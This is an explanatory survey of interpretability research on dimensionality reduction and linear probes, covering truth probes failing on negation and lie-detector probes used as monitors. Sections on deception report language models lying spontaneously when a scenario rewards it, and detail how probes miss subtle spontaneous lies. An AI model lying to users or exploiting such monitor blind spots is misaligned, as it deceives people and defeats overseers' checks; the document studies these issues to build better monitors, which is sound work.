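In large language models, a projection to a few dimensions can fail to predict the model's behaviour even on text from the same source as the text it was fitted to. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, tested this on six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. He fitted projections to Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on other passages from the same collection.

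In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two of 768 directions hold 90% of the variance. But keeping only the top 32 principal components raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269, while removing only the variation along the top two left the predictions on a sample passage essentially unchanged. All six models tested needed 70% to 90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their original perplexity. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a perplexity of 3,441 for GPT-2 after keeping only eight dimensions, which hold about 95% of the variance.

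The paper suggests multiplying a direction's variance by its sensitivity, or how strongly the output responds to a change along it. Quemy measured sensitivity directly by adding small changes of equal size to GPT-2's final activations. Changes along the eight highest-variance directions altered the predictions about a fifth as much as changes along random directions.

A direction in the final activation can also matter to a prediction even if changes along it barely move the model's next-token scores overall. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studies the matrix that turns the final activation into these scores, and finds that some of these directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. The paper recommends measuring importance by the effect on the prediction itself.

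A high percentage of explained variance may also be specific to one layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one direction accounts for 93% of the variance at layer 4 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. That share is about 4% in untrained copies of the model, and it falls to 6% after the trained model's final normalisation. A two-dimensional plot of layer 4 would explain nearly all the variance but show little of what distinguishes one prompt from another.

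Average perplexity hides large differences between tokens. Quemy found that 34% of GPT-2's predictions survived compression to eight dimensions, while 39% needed more than 128. Rare tokens generally needed more dimensions. Predictions may therefore degrade more on new prompts with many technical terms or unusual names than the average on familiar text suggests, although Quemy did not test that shift separately.

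Predicting one aspect of a model's behaviour can take far fewer dimensions than predicting its full output. In the middle of GPT-2, six coordinates were enough to predict most of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next token. A researcher who cares only about whether the model refuses a request should therefore compare refusals, because a projection might preserve them even if it changes the exact wording.

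### Whether broader fitting data closes the gap

In the film example, adding the new kind of input, mild reviews, to the fitting set doesn't stop a one-dimensional PCA from dropping b. b accounts for only 2% of the variance when the set has equal numbers of strong and mild reviews, and only 20% when all the reviews are mild.

Choosing the direction by its effect on the score doesn't help with the original fitting set of strong reviews either. There, a contributes 100 to the variance of the score and 5b contributes 25, so the rule still keeps a. On mild reviews the contributions are 4 and 25, so it keeps b. A one-dimensional projection therefore needs both the right data and the right criterion. Keeping a second dimension would solve the problem in this example, but a real model may require hundreds of dimensions.

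Friedman and colleagues didn't test fitting on broader data, but they expect that clusters would be more faithful if the fitting set included deeper nesting. They warn that important features with little variance could still be lost. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) divides the reconstruction error on new data into a part that no refit can remove and a part that comes from having fitted the wrong subspace. The second part grows at most with the square of the distance between the fitted subspace and the one that best fits the new data. This is a good reason to refit when the subspace has moved, but a smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions are preserved.

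The best evidence from large models comes from work on reducing memory use. A language model stores the keys of all earlier tokens and their *values*, the vectors that attention passes on. For long texts these can fill several gigabytes. Some methods fit a projection to the keys and values once and reuse it for every later prompt, which is close to Friedman and colleagues' test.

Some results suggest that a projection fitted to one dataset can hold on others. In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran PCA on the attention keys of 11 models and found that about 80 of 128 dimensions typically held 90% of the variance. The number was consistent across Wikipedia, web pages and books, but the directions may have differed, and all three collections are English text. *Eigen Attention* (2024) reports similar benchmark scores for one model whether its projection was fitted to web pages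 or to instructions with answers.

Staniszewski and Łańcucki (2025) tested a larger shift in *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference*. They fitted PCA to keys and values from different kinds of text, compressed the keys and values of Mistral NeMo 12B by a factor of 32, and ran the model on standard tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Text used to fit PCA | School maths problems | Finding an entry in a long list |
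|---|---|---|
| No compression | 61.9 | 99.5 |
| Web pages and worked maths solutions | 63.1 | 98.1 |
| Python code | 59.0 | 99.7 |
| Assembly code | 55.2 | 99.6 |
| C code | 50.2 | 96.2 |

Fitting the projection to C code instead of the mixed text lowered the maths score by almost 13 points, but lowered the score for finding list entries by only 2. A researcher who tested only finding list entries would have thought that the projection carried over well. The exact ranking of the programming languages is less reliable, because the score for assembly code was higher at 64-fold compression than at 32-fold. The method also rounds the coordinates, so the loss doesn't come from the projection alone.

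Fitting to a mixture of web pages and maths mattered most under heavy compression. At a compression factor of 32, fitting to either alone worked about as well. At a factor of 256, fitting to the mixture recovered 40% of list entries, compared with 14% for web pages alone and 21% for maths alone. A projection used for interpretation usually keeps very few dimensions, so it may be similarly sensitive to the contents of its fitting set.

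Staniszewski and Łańcucki also fitted a projection to a single prompt, the narrowest possible fitting set, on Llama 3.1 8B, using PCA without rounding. When they compressed only the prompt's keys and values, the model solved 56.7% of the maths problems. When they used the same projection for the text the model then generated, the score fell to 31.4%. With a projection fitted once to a broad collection and keeping an eighth of the dimensions, the model scored 56.9% under the same conditions. The prompt probably had fewer tokens than the projection had directions, so PCA could reproduce the prompt perfectly while dropping whatever was new in the continuation.

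Linear formulas can predict some attention heads' keys and values from those of other heads. According to *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026), performance can fall when researchers fit these formulas to maths and use them on code or psychology questions, but some formulas fitted to one subject work well on another.

These memory-saving experiments measure test scores instead of agreement with the original model. Two models can both score 60% while failing on different questions, so an unchanged score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than unchanged answers. For interpretation, comparing the answers one by one, separately for each kind of prompt, is better.

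Changing the criterion can also help. Quemy trained compressions to preserve GPT-2's predictions instead of its activations. With 32 dimensions at the first layer, this gave a perplexity of 178, compared with 646 for the best linear projection. He reports that compressions like this also worked on other text collections without retraining. But 178 is still about six times GPT-2's original perplexity of 29.3. A compression with few enough dimensions for a person to inspect will probably omit much of what a language model uses to predict text, even when the data and criterion are well chosen.

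## Judging whether a probe has found the concept or something correlated with it

Because a probe uses labels, it can find a direction that PCA would drop for having little variance. But if two properties always occur together in the fitting set, the labels can't show which one the researcher meant. The probe will use both, relying more on whichever is easier to read from the activations.

### How a correlated property takes over a probe

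Suppose a researcher fits a probe for truth to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". In the true statements, the city and the country are also closely associated, because their names often appear together in text. Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first, x₁, is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second, x₂, is +3 when the names are closely associated and −3 when they aren't. Both coordinates also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

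The best linear probe weights each coordinate by how far it separates the two labels, divided by the variance of its noise. Here the weights are 1 and 3:

score = x₁ + 3x₂

True statements have an average score of 1 + 9 = 10, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. The average is 3.16 standard deviations above the boundary at zero, so the probe is right 99.9% of the time. A probe that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time, so anyone who compares the two on held-out statements of the same kind will choose the wrong one.

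| New statements | What happens to x₂ | Probe with weights 1 and 3 | Probe on x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same | Follows the label | 99.9% | 84% |
| "51 is larger than 38" | Only noise around 0 | 62% | 84% |
| Affirmative and negated statements, mixed equally | ±3, unrelated to the label | 50% | 84% |
| "The city of Paris is not in France" | Opposite to the label | 0.6% | 84% |

Fitting the probe to an equal mix of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because the association then carries no information about the label and x₂ gets a weight of zero. A few negated statements are not enough. If they make up 10% of the fitting set, linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that takes the noise into account, gives weights of 1 and 0.57. The probe is then right on 92% of all statements but only 27% of the negated ones. It gets most negated statements right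 only when they make up more than a sixth of the fitting set. For a probe that subtracts the average false activation from the average true one, the share must exceed 44%.

### Truth probes that fail on "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. They used statements on six topics, such as animals and inventions, and always tested a probe on a topic it had not been trained on. The probes did well, which seemed to show they had found a general representation of truth.

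Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and obtained similar results. A probe on the last layer classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly without having seen any during fitting. They then negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 40.8%. Across two topics and three layers, five of the six results on negated statements were below 50%. (A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 17% on the facts, so these probes did respond to it somewhat.)

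A broader fitting set included the affirmative version of every test fact and 550 negated statements about companies. With this set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%, depending on the layer. The probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data can't completely remove this problem. A researcher can only label statements whose truth is clear, and clearly true statements also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say. Removing all these correlations would require statements that nobody can label with confidence. Wrong labels make the problem worse. For example, "Humans have five senses" is labeled true in Azaria and Mitchell's data, so a probe that detects common belief is scored as correct on it.

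A probe trained without labels can also learn something other than the concept. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), by Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident probabilities that add up to 1. But a probe can meet both conditions by detecting "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS, the last-layer probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and was right 55% of the time.

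### Cleaner data and a general direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, agreed that the earlier probes might have found something other than truth, but argued that larger models have a general direction for truth. They wrote simple, unambiguous statements from a few fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and a negated version of each. They fitted probes to some templates and tested them on others, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

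The main concern was that a probe might detect how probable the text is. Truth and probability are strongly correlated for the affirmative city statements (r = 0.85) but negatively correlated for the negated ones (r = −0.63), because "France" is the most likely word after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe fitted to text that was merely probable or improbable did worse than chance on some of the negated sets. Fitting probes to statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other templates. On the two larger models, probes fitted only to "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Neither probability nor similar wording easily explains that result.

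Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference between the two class averages to logistic regression. Logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other properties that vary in the fitting set, even those unrelated to the label. Unrelated properties cancel out in the difference between averages, so its direction doesn't tilt. But the difference keeps any property correlated with the label, so it depends on a balanced fitting set, as the 44% figure above illustrates.

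Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the negation failures with two directions. In simplified form, an activation is

h = c + τg + τps

Here c is a part unrelated to truth, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and s is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. Among affirmative statements, true ones therefore differ from false ones along g + s. Among negated ones, they differ along g − s. If a probe uses the direction g + s, a true negated statement moves its score by

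(g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

When s is longer than g, the average score is negative, and the probe is wrong more often than right. In the worked example, g has length 1 and s has length 3, so the average score is −8, which produces the 0.6% in the table. An equal mix of affirmative and negated statements cancels s and leaves g.

This also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in the 13-billion-parameter model. The directions for affirmative and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then became perpendicular and finally aligned, as the formula predicts if s starts out longer than g and ends up shorter.

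Bürger and colleagues used a method that separates the two directions and reached 94% accuracy, both on simple statements and on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios. So Levinstein and Herrmann were right about the early probes, but the problem with negation could be fixed.

### Instructions and rewording

Balancing the fitting set for negation still leaves other properties correlated with truth. When a model is answering honestly, for example, the correct answer is also the one its instructions call for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this overlap "perfect aliasing". It studies a model trained by rewards to play a game in which its role determines whether it should give the true answer. In the cooperative role, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so no amount of data from that role can separate them. When the role changes, a probe that tracks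 the prescribed answer identifies the false answer as true. An observer could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth, but the same kind of probe still found the true answer in the middle layers.

The paper recommends fitting truth probes to both cooperative and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception exist. It also recommends reporting results for each new condition from both the original, unchanged probe and a probe refitted to the new data. If the original fails but the refitted one works, the information is still in the activations and the first probe used the wrong direction. If both fail, the information may be missing, or a linear probe may be unable to read it.

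In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation into French and Spanish, then refitted their probes to each altered version. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models. Llama 3.1 8B's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. The AUROC fell as the text became less like ordinary writing, by an amount that varied with the data. It also fell on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form. If the activations separate true from false less well, broader fitting data can't fully restore a probe's performance. However, heavy typos and machine translation can make a statement harder to understand, so some of the decline may reflect the model's misunderstanding rather than a fragile representation of truth.

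Probes vary widely in how well they work on edited prompts without being refitted. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), which studied models fine-tuned on wrong answers, a direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Swapping individual words reduced performance about as much as translating the question into another language and back, so the direction probably depended on exact wording. By contrast, a probe in *Latent Undertow* (2026), fitted to about 135,000 prompts from 29 datasets, lost 0.55, 2.8 and 12.0 percentage points on three measures when each prompt contained about three typos. The two papers used different edits and labels, so the comparison doesn't prove that the larger fitting set helped.

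*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), which fitted a truth probe to more than 40 datasets, gives better evidence that variety in the training data helps. Adding different datasets improved results on new tasks considerably, while adding more examples mattered less. The paper suggests that a universal direction for truth may exist. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) found instead that each task has its own direction. These results are compatible if a probe fitted to one task mostly picks up properties specific to that task, while a probe fitted to many tasks finds a weaker signal they share. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also describes the evidence as divided. A truth probe fitted to a single task therefore shouldn't be assumed to work on another.

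### Probes for proficiency, grammar and tree structure

Truth is an unusually difficult concept to label, so it is worth comparing these results with probes for other properties.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used probes to predict how well people write in a foreign language. They tested five types of probe on seven models, using 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, graded from beginner to advanced. Agreement with the human grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.587 on held-out essays from the same collections and 0.379 on essays from a collection left out of the fitting set. (The paper calls this a 37.9% drop, but these averages give 35%.) A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes lost most of their advantage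 over it.

The drop probably occurred because a probe could predict the grade by recognising the collection. Only 2 of 806 essays in the Italian collection were above the lower intermediate level, compared with 373 of 488 in one of the English collections. The collections also differed in topic and in how people assigned the grades. One used the level of the student's course, and another used crowdsourced comparisons between essays. Some of the drop may therefore come from inconsistent grades, which no probe could predict.

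Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used much better-balanced data, made up of pairs of sentences that differ in little except grammar, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They fitted each probe by subtracting the average ungrammatical activation from the average grammatical one, and counted it as successful if it was reliably at least 5 points more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels. For each of 25 models, they fitted a probe to each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40.

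Excluding tests on the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by only about 2 points for probes that used the end of the sentence, and 4 points for those that used the word that breaks the grammar. These figures understate how much accuracy probes lose on a different phenomenon, because only a minority of the 1,600 combinations tested the same one. Accuracy was about 7% higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena at the end of the sentence, and 14% higher at the word that breaks the grammar. Still, probes for one kind of error often detected quite different ones.

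They also tested whether the probes relied on probability, the most obvious alternative explanation, by taking the grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their data and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. Probes that relied on probability would then have failed on ordinary sentences, but the largest drop in accuracy for any model was 3.2 points. This is strong evidence against that explanation, although the signal is modest. In the five strongest models, successful probes were right about 67% of the time on English.

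In *H-Probes* (2026), by Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, the models had to find the shortest path between two or three nodes of a small tree with randomly numbered nodes. The researchers took the activations at the nodes named in the answer and fitted two probes. One predicted the distance between two nodes as

distance(a, b) = ‖B(xₐ − x_b)‖

where xₐ and x_b are the nodes' activations, reduced to ten dimensions by PCA, and B is a fitted matrix. The other predicted a node's depth, or its number of steps from the root. They fitted both to trees with one or two levels below the root and tested them on trees with three or four. Predicted distances still correlated strongly with the true ones. For depth, the correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.3.

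Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance depends only on how two nodes relate to each other, while depth requires a stable reference to the root. Another possible reason is that the depth probe learned to detect leaves (nodes with no nodes below them) rather than depth. More than 90% of the fitting examples used trees with two levels, where every node at depth 2 is a leaf. In a deeper tree, many nodes at depth 2 are not leaves, so such a probe would fail.

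The distance result has a similar weakness. Along a shortest path, the distance between two nodes equals the number of steps between them in the written answer, so the probe could have measured how far apart the nodes were in the text rather than in the tree. Success on deeper trees doesn't rule this out, because the two distances are equal there too.

| Property | Correlated properties in the fitting set | What changed in the test | Result |
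|---|---|---|---|
| Language proficiency | Language, topic and collection | All of them | Large drop |
| Grammaticality | Few, because of the sentence pairs | Type of error, and probability in a separate test | Moderate loss of accuracy |
| Tree distance | Position in the answer | Size of the tree, but not the link with position | Strong transfer |
| Tree depth | Being a leaf | Size of the tree and the link with leaves | Weak transfer |

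Variety in the fitting data doesn't by itself explain the differences between these results. The proficiency probes had the most varied fitting set and the clearest failure, while some grammar probes worked on new phenomena after fitting to just one. Variety helps when a misleading property is linked to the label in different ways in different datasets, so that its effects cancel, but it helps less when each dataset has its own misleading property. The test set also has to break the correlation between the property and the label, as the tree-distance result shows. A researcher who suspects a particular property should build a test set in which relying on it gives the wrong label.

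A probe may also be more likely to find the property itself, rather than something correlated with it, when the model needs that property for its own task. A model can't find a path reliably without some record of how the nodes connect, and grammar helps to predict the next word. The models in the proficiency study mainly learned which texts have similar meanings, and the writer's skill matters less for that. This explanation is plausible, but neither the proficiency study nor the grammar study tested whether the model uses what the probe found.

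### What a causal test adds

To test that, a researcher changes the activations along the probe's direction and checks whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this with truth. They showed the model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and asked it to label another one. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The test works as follows:

1. Measure the average D for true statements and for false ones.
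2. Add the probe's direction to the activations of the false statements, scaled so that, by the probe's own score, the average false statement becomes an average true one.
3. Measure D for the false statements again, and calculate

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the change did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The table shows the effect on statements about Spanish words in the 13-billion-parameter model.

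| Fitting set | Logistic regression | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| City statements and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Probable and improbable text, without truth labels | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The two kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but moving activations along their directions had very different effects on the model, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to its direction's influence. Part of the difference may come from the step sizes. The step for a difference between averages is the whole distance between the two averages, while the step for logistic regression is only the part of that distance that lies along its own direction, so it can never be longer.

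The most important result is in the last row, where a direction for probable text is a poor truth probe, yet adding it made the model label many false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark note that truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), but they leave open exactly why adding the direction had this effect. The causal test can fail to distinguish truth from a correlated property, just as an accuracy test can. Repeating it on the negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would better separate truth from probability.

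A large effect shows that a direction contains something the model uses, but most of the direction may be irrelevant to the output. In the worked example, suppose the model's output depends only on x₁, the coordinate for truth. The difference between the class averages is (2, 6), mostly along x₂. Adding it to the activation for a false statement raises x₁ by 2, exactly enough to produce the output for a true statement. The effect is therefore 1, even though a probe along this direction is wrong on nearly all negated statements.

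Dawes and colleagues removed the six dimensions that their two probes used, and the model solved far fewer tree problems. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six leading principal components of the activations from the model's reasoning. On school maths problems, removing the probes' dimensions lowered one model's accuracy by 34 points, compared with 6 for random dimensions. For another model, the drops were 5.5 and 2.7 points. The random dimensions serve as a control, since removing any part of an activation can disrupt the model. But as Dawes and colleagues point out, the probes' dimensions may also carry other information that the model needs.

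The result also depends on which output is measured. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* measured both Llama 3.1 8B's yes-or-no judgement of whether a behaviour is present in a dialogue and how strongly its own replies show that behaviour, which another model rated from 1 to 10. For deception, the difference between averages changed the judgement most but barely changed the replies. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim, one setting raised the rating from about 1 to over 9 but moved the judgement in the opposite direction. That rise is hard to interpret because the replies also became much less coherent.

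The direction that detected a behaviour best was often not the one that changed the output most. A monitor only has to recognise the behaviour, so a small causal effect is no reason to discard a probe that stays accurate when known shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Someone who claims to have found the model's own representation of a concept needs evidence of both this accuracy and a causal effect on the output. The causal test should also use inputs where the concept occurs without its likely correlates, or the correlates occur without the concept.

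## Choosing training data and probe design for prompts of a new kind

Researchers can use a test set to expose a shortcut they already suspect, but they cannot list every shortcut before deploying a probe. They can make failure less likely by choosing which prompts to collect, which layer and tokens to read, how to combine the tokens, and what type of probe to fit. Most results below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

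### How many prompts, and of which kinds

Real examples of harmful or risky conversations are scarce, so developers usually ask a language model to write some. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many of these synthetic conversations a probe needs for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply would harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each property had four to six test sets, each with a different kind of conversation. The high-stakes test sets included chatbot conversations and clinical documents. Each instruction-following test set covered a different way of failing, such as refusing a harmless question or repeating the answer to an earlier one.

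Four language models wrote the conversations used to fit the probes. A *general* prompt gave the model a definition of the property and one example. A *detailed* prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty fitted probes to between 10 and 590 of these conversations, using activations from layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The table gives the AUROC with detailed prompts, averaged over the four models that wrote the conversations.

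| Property | 10 conversations | 80 | 170 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction followed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Probes fitted to the test distributions reached about 0.98 for all three properties, so the activations contain enough information and the synthetic data falls short. Adding more conversations didn't make up for the kinds that were missing. With general prompts, instruction probes averaged only 0.71 even at 590 conversations, and with Llama 3.3 70B as the writer, they peaked at 0.78 with 80 conversations and then fell to 0.71.

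To find out why instructions need so much more data, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC as the number of conversations n grew:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U is the plateau and k is the steepness. When n equals m, the probe has made half of its gain, so m is called the *half-gain size*. Checkervarty measured the half-gain size for each test set with two fitting sets, one containing only conversations of the same kind as the test set and one containing a mix of all the kinds. A third fitting set, with every kind except the test set's own, showed how well a probe could do when fitted only to the other kinds.

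| Property | Half-gain size, own kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Share of the gain left without the own kind | AUROC of a probe fitted to one kind, on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Instruction followed | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |

A probe needs about the same amount of data to learn a single kind of conversation, whichever property it detects. The properties differ in how well training on one kind carries over to another. A probe trained to detect high stakes in chats can mostly detect them in clinical notes, but one trained to detect unjustified refusals isn't much help in detecting stale answers. Checkervarty estimates that this difference accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instructions and the other two properties (on a logarithmic scale), and 66% when the fitting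 conversations are real.

This gives a way to plan a data set before seeing any real traffic. List the K kinds of conversation that the property covers, generate some of each, fit a probe to one kind at a time and measure its average AUROC, T, on the others. The mixed set then needs roughly this many times as much data as a single kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If the kinds substitute perfectly for one another, T is 1 and so is R. If a probe fitted to one kind is at chance on the others, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For real instruction conversations, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so R is 5.1. Multiplying R by the half-gain size for one kind, 17, predicts about 87 for the mixture, and the measured value was 75. The rule's predictions were within a factor of two of the measured values for 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations, but only 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. The rule predicts only how much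 data a probe needs for half the gain, and getting close to the plateau takes several times more.

Three properties are too few to tell how general the pattern is. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by using real conversations from the same sources as the test sets, so the results for general prompts are probably a little optimistic.

### Transfers that held and transfers that failed

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* ranks its probes by how well they work on new data. It fits five probes per behaviour to activations from Llama 3.1 8B: two that read only the last token, two that average over tokens, and one that learns which tokens to weight. The table gives the best of the five in each test.

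| Behaviour | Fitting set | New data | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | True facts, after a system prompt that calls the assistant honest or deceptive | Identical answers that are honest or deceptive depending on the scenario | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Deception | The same | Role-play in which the honest and deceptive answers differ | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| High stakes | Invented single messages | Real conversations with several turns | 1.00 | 0.77 |
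| Sycophancy | Replies to a professor's claims about cities, companies and similar topics | The same template with arithmetic | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Transfer succeeded in the two cases that kept the format of the fitting set and failed in the two that changed it. Perfect separation on familiar data did not predict whether transfer would succeed.

Model size is unlikely to be the main reason the high-stakes probe failed. The paper suggests that larger models would do better, since others have reported about 0.96 on both of the failed tests with 70-billion-parameter models. But it also cites an experiment in which the same kind of probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Checkervarty used the same 2,984 real conversations as a test set and reached 0.94 with 80 synthetic conversations, some of which had several turns. The model and the probe were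 different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it suggests that the 3,000 single messages in the fitting set were the wrong kind of data.

### Scripted behaviour and text from other models

A probe's training data is *on-policy* if the model under study wrote the text and *off-policy* if a person or another model did. On-policy text can still be unnatural, for instance when the prompt instructs the model to lie. Off-policy text and instructed behaviour are both easier to label, but a monitor has to detect behaviour that nobody requested.

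Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. Probes fitted to spontaneous lies reached 98% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies) on instructed cases. On spontaneous cases, the best probe fitted to instructed lies reached 89%, compared with 93% for one fitted to spontaneous lies. The 89% is slightly inflated because it comes from the token positions that worked best on the test data.

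The instructed probes did much worse at identifying the type of lie. They correctly labelled 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but nearly all honest replies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the obvious ones.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger failure. Its detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but at the threshold used, it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. A lower threshold would have helped little, because the detector barely ranked spontaneous lies above truthful replies. The paper notes that the missed lies are subtle, whereas Luikham's scenarios were designed to tempt the model into clear lies. Success on instructed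 lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch spontaneous ones.

On-policy test data can reveal other problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer factual questions in 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested eight existing linear probes that differed mainly in their fitting data. In many of the older fitting sets, the system prompt alone revealed whether the answer was honest. The new tests removed that clue by placing the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, and many of the probes failed.

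They also built three test sets in which the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted the persona's belief or broke a formatting instruction. Every existing probe failed at least one of these. A new linear probe passed all three and separated true from false answers best under the personas. Its training data combined elementary facts with answers that conflicted with an instruction, so following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. Here "false" means contrary to what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Finding out what the persona believes would require different labels.

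Using the model's own text sometimes helps only a little. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains a language model to interpret another model's activations. Replacing web pages with the studied model's own reasoning raised the interpreter's score from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance. The new text also differed in subject and style, so even this small gain may not come from authorship alone. Checkervarty cites a finding by Kirch and colleagues that how the data is generated matters most for behaviours defined by intent, which would make deception one of the harder cases.

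### Which layer and which tokens to read

Familiar data may not show which layer is best for new prompts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* picks layers by performance on held-out parts of the training data, which gives layer 12 of 32 for deception, layer 20 for high stakes and layer 19 for sycophancy. For deception, probes at every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996, so the choice of layer 12 was almost arbitrary. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses the layer halfway through the model, which is a reasonable default until the developer can compare a few layers on a new kind of prompt.

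The token position can matter far more. In Luikham's experiment, probes for spontaneous lies were right 93% of the time when they read the reply, but only 53% when they read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything deceptive. When a model is instructed to lie, the prompt contains the instruction, so a probe that reads the prompt can succeed by detecting it.

It also helps to leave out tokens that can't carry the property. In the high-stakes fitting set, 53% of the tokens were formatting markers identical in every example, so the researchers excluded them. For deception, they excluded the system prompt because it contained the word "honest" or "deceptive".

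### Averaging hides a brief signal

A probe that reads many tokens has to turn their scores into one. The simplest method is to average them:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that each score 5, and all other tokens score 0 on average. The average score is then 20 × 5 / 200 = 0.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but 0.005 in a prompt of 20,000. If the scores of ordinary tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their average over 20,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.007. The harmful passage raises the average by less than this, so lowering the threshold can't make detection reliable.

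An *attention probe* learns to give some tokens more weight, but it has the same problem because the weights must add up to 1. If each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, the passage has 69% of the total weight in the short prompt and only 2% in the long one.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but causes false alarms, because a long prompt gives ordinary tokens more chances to score high by accident. With a threshold of 4 and independent scores, this happens in 0.6% of harmless prompts with 200 tokens and 47% of those with 20,000. A compromise is to average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. The harmful run still averages 5, but the variation between ordinary runs falls to 0.32, so an accidental 4 is practically impossible. (Neighbouring tokens in real text tend to have similar scores, so the benefit is smaller there.)

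### Error rates on long prompts and conversations

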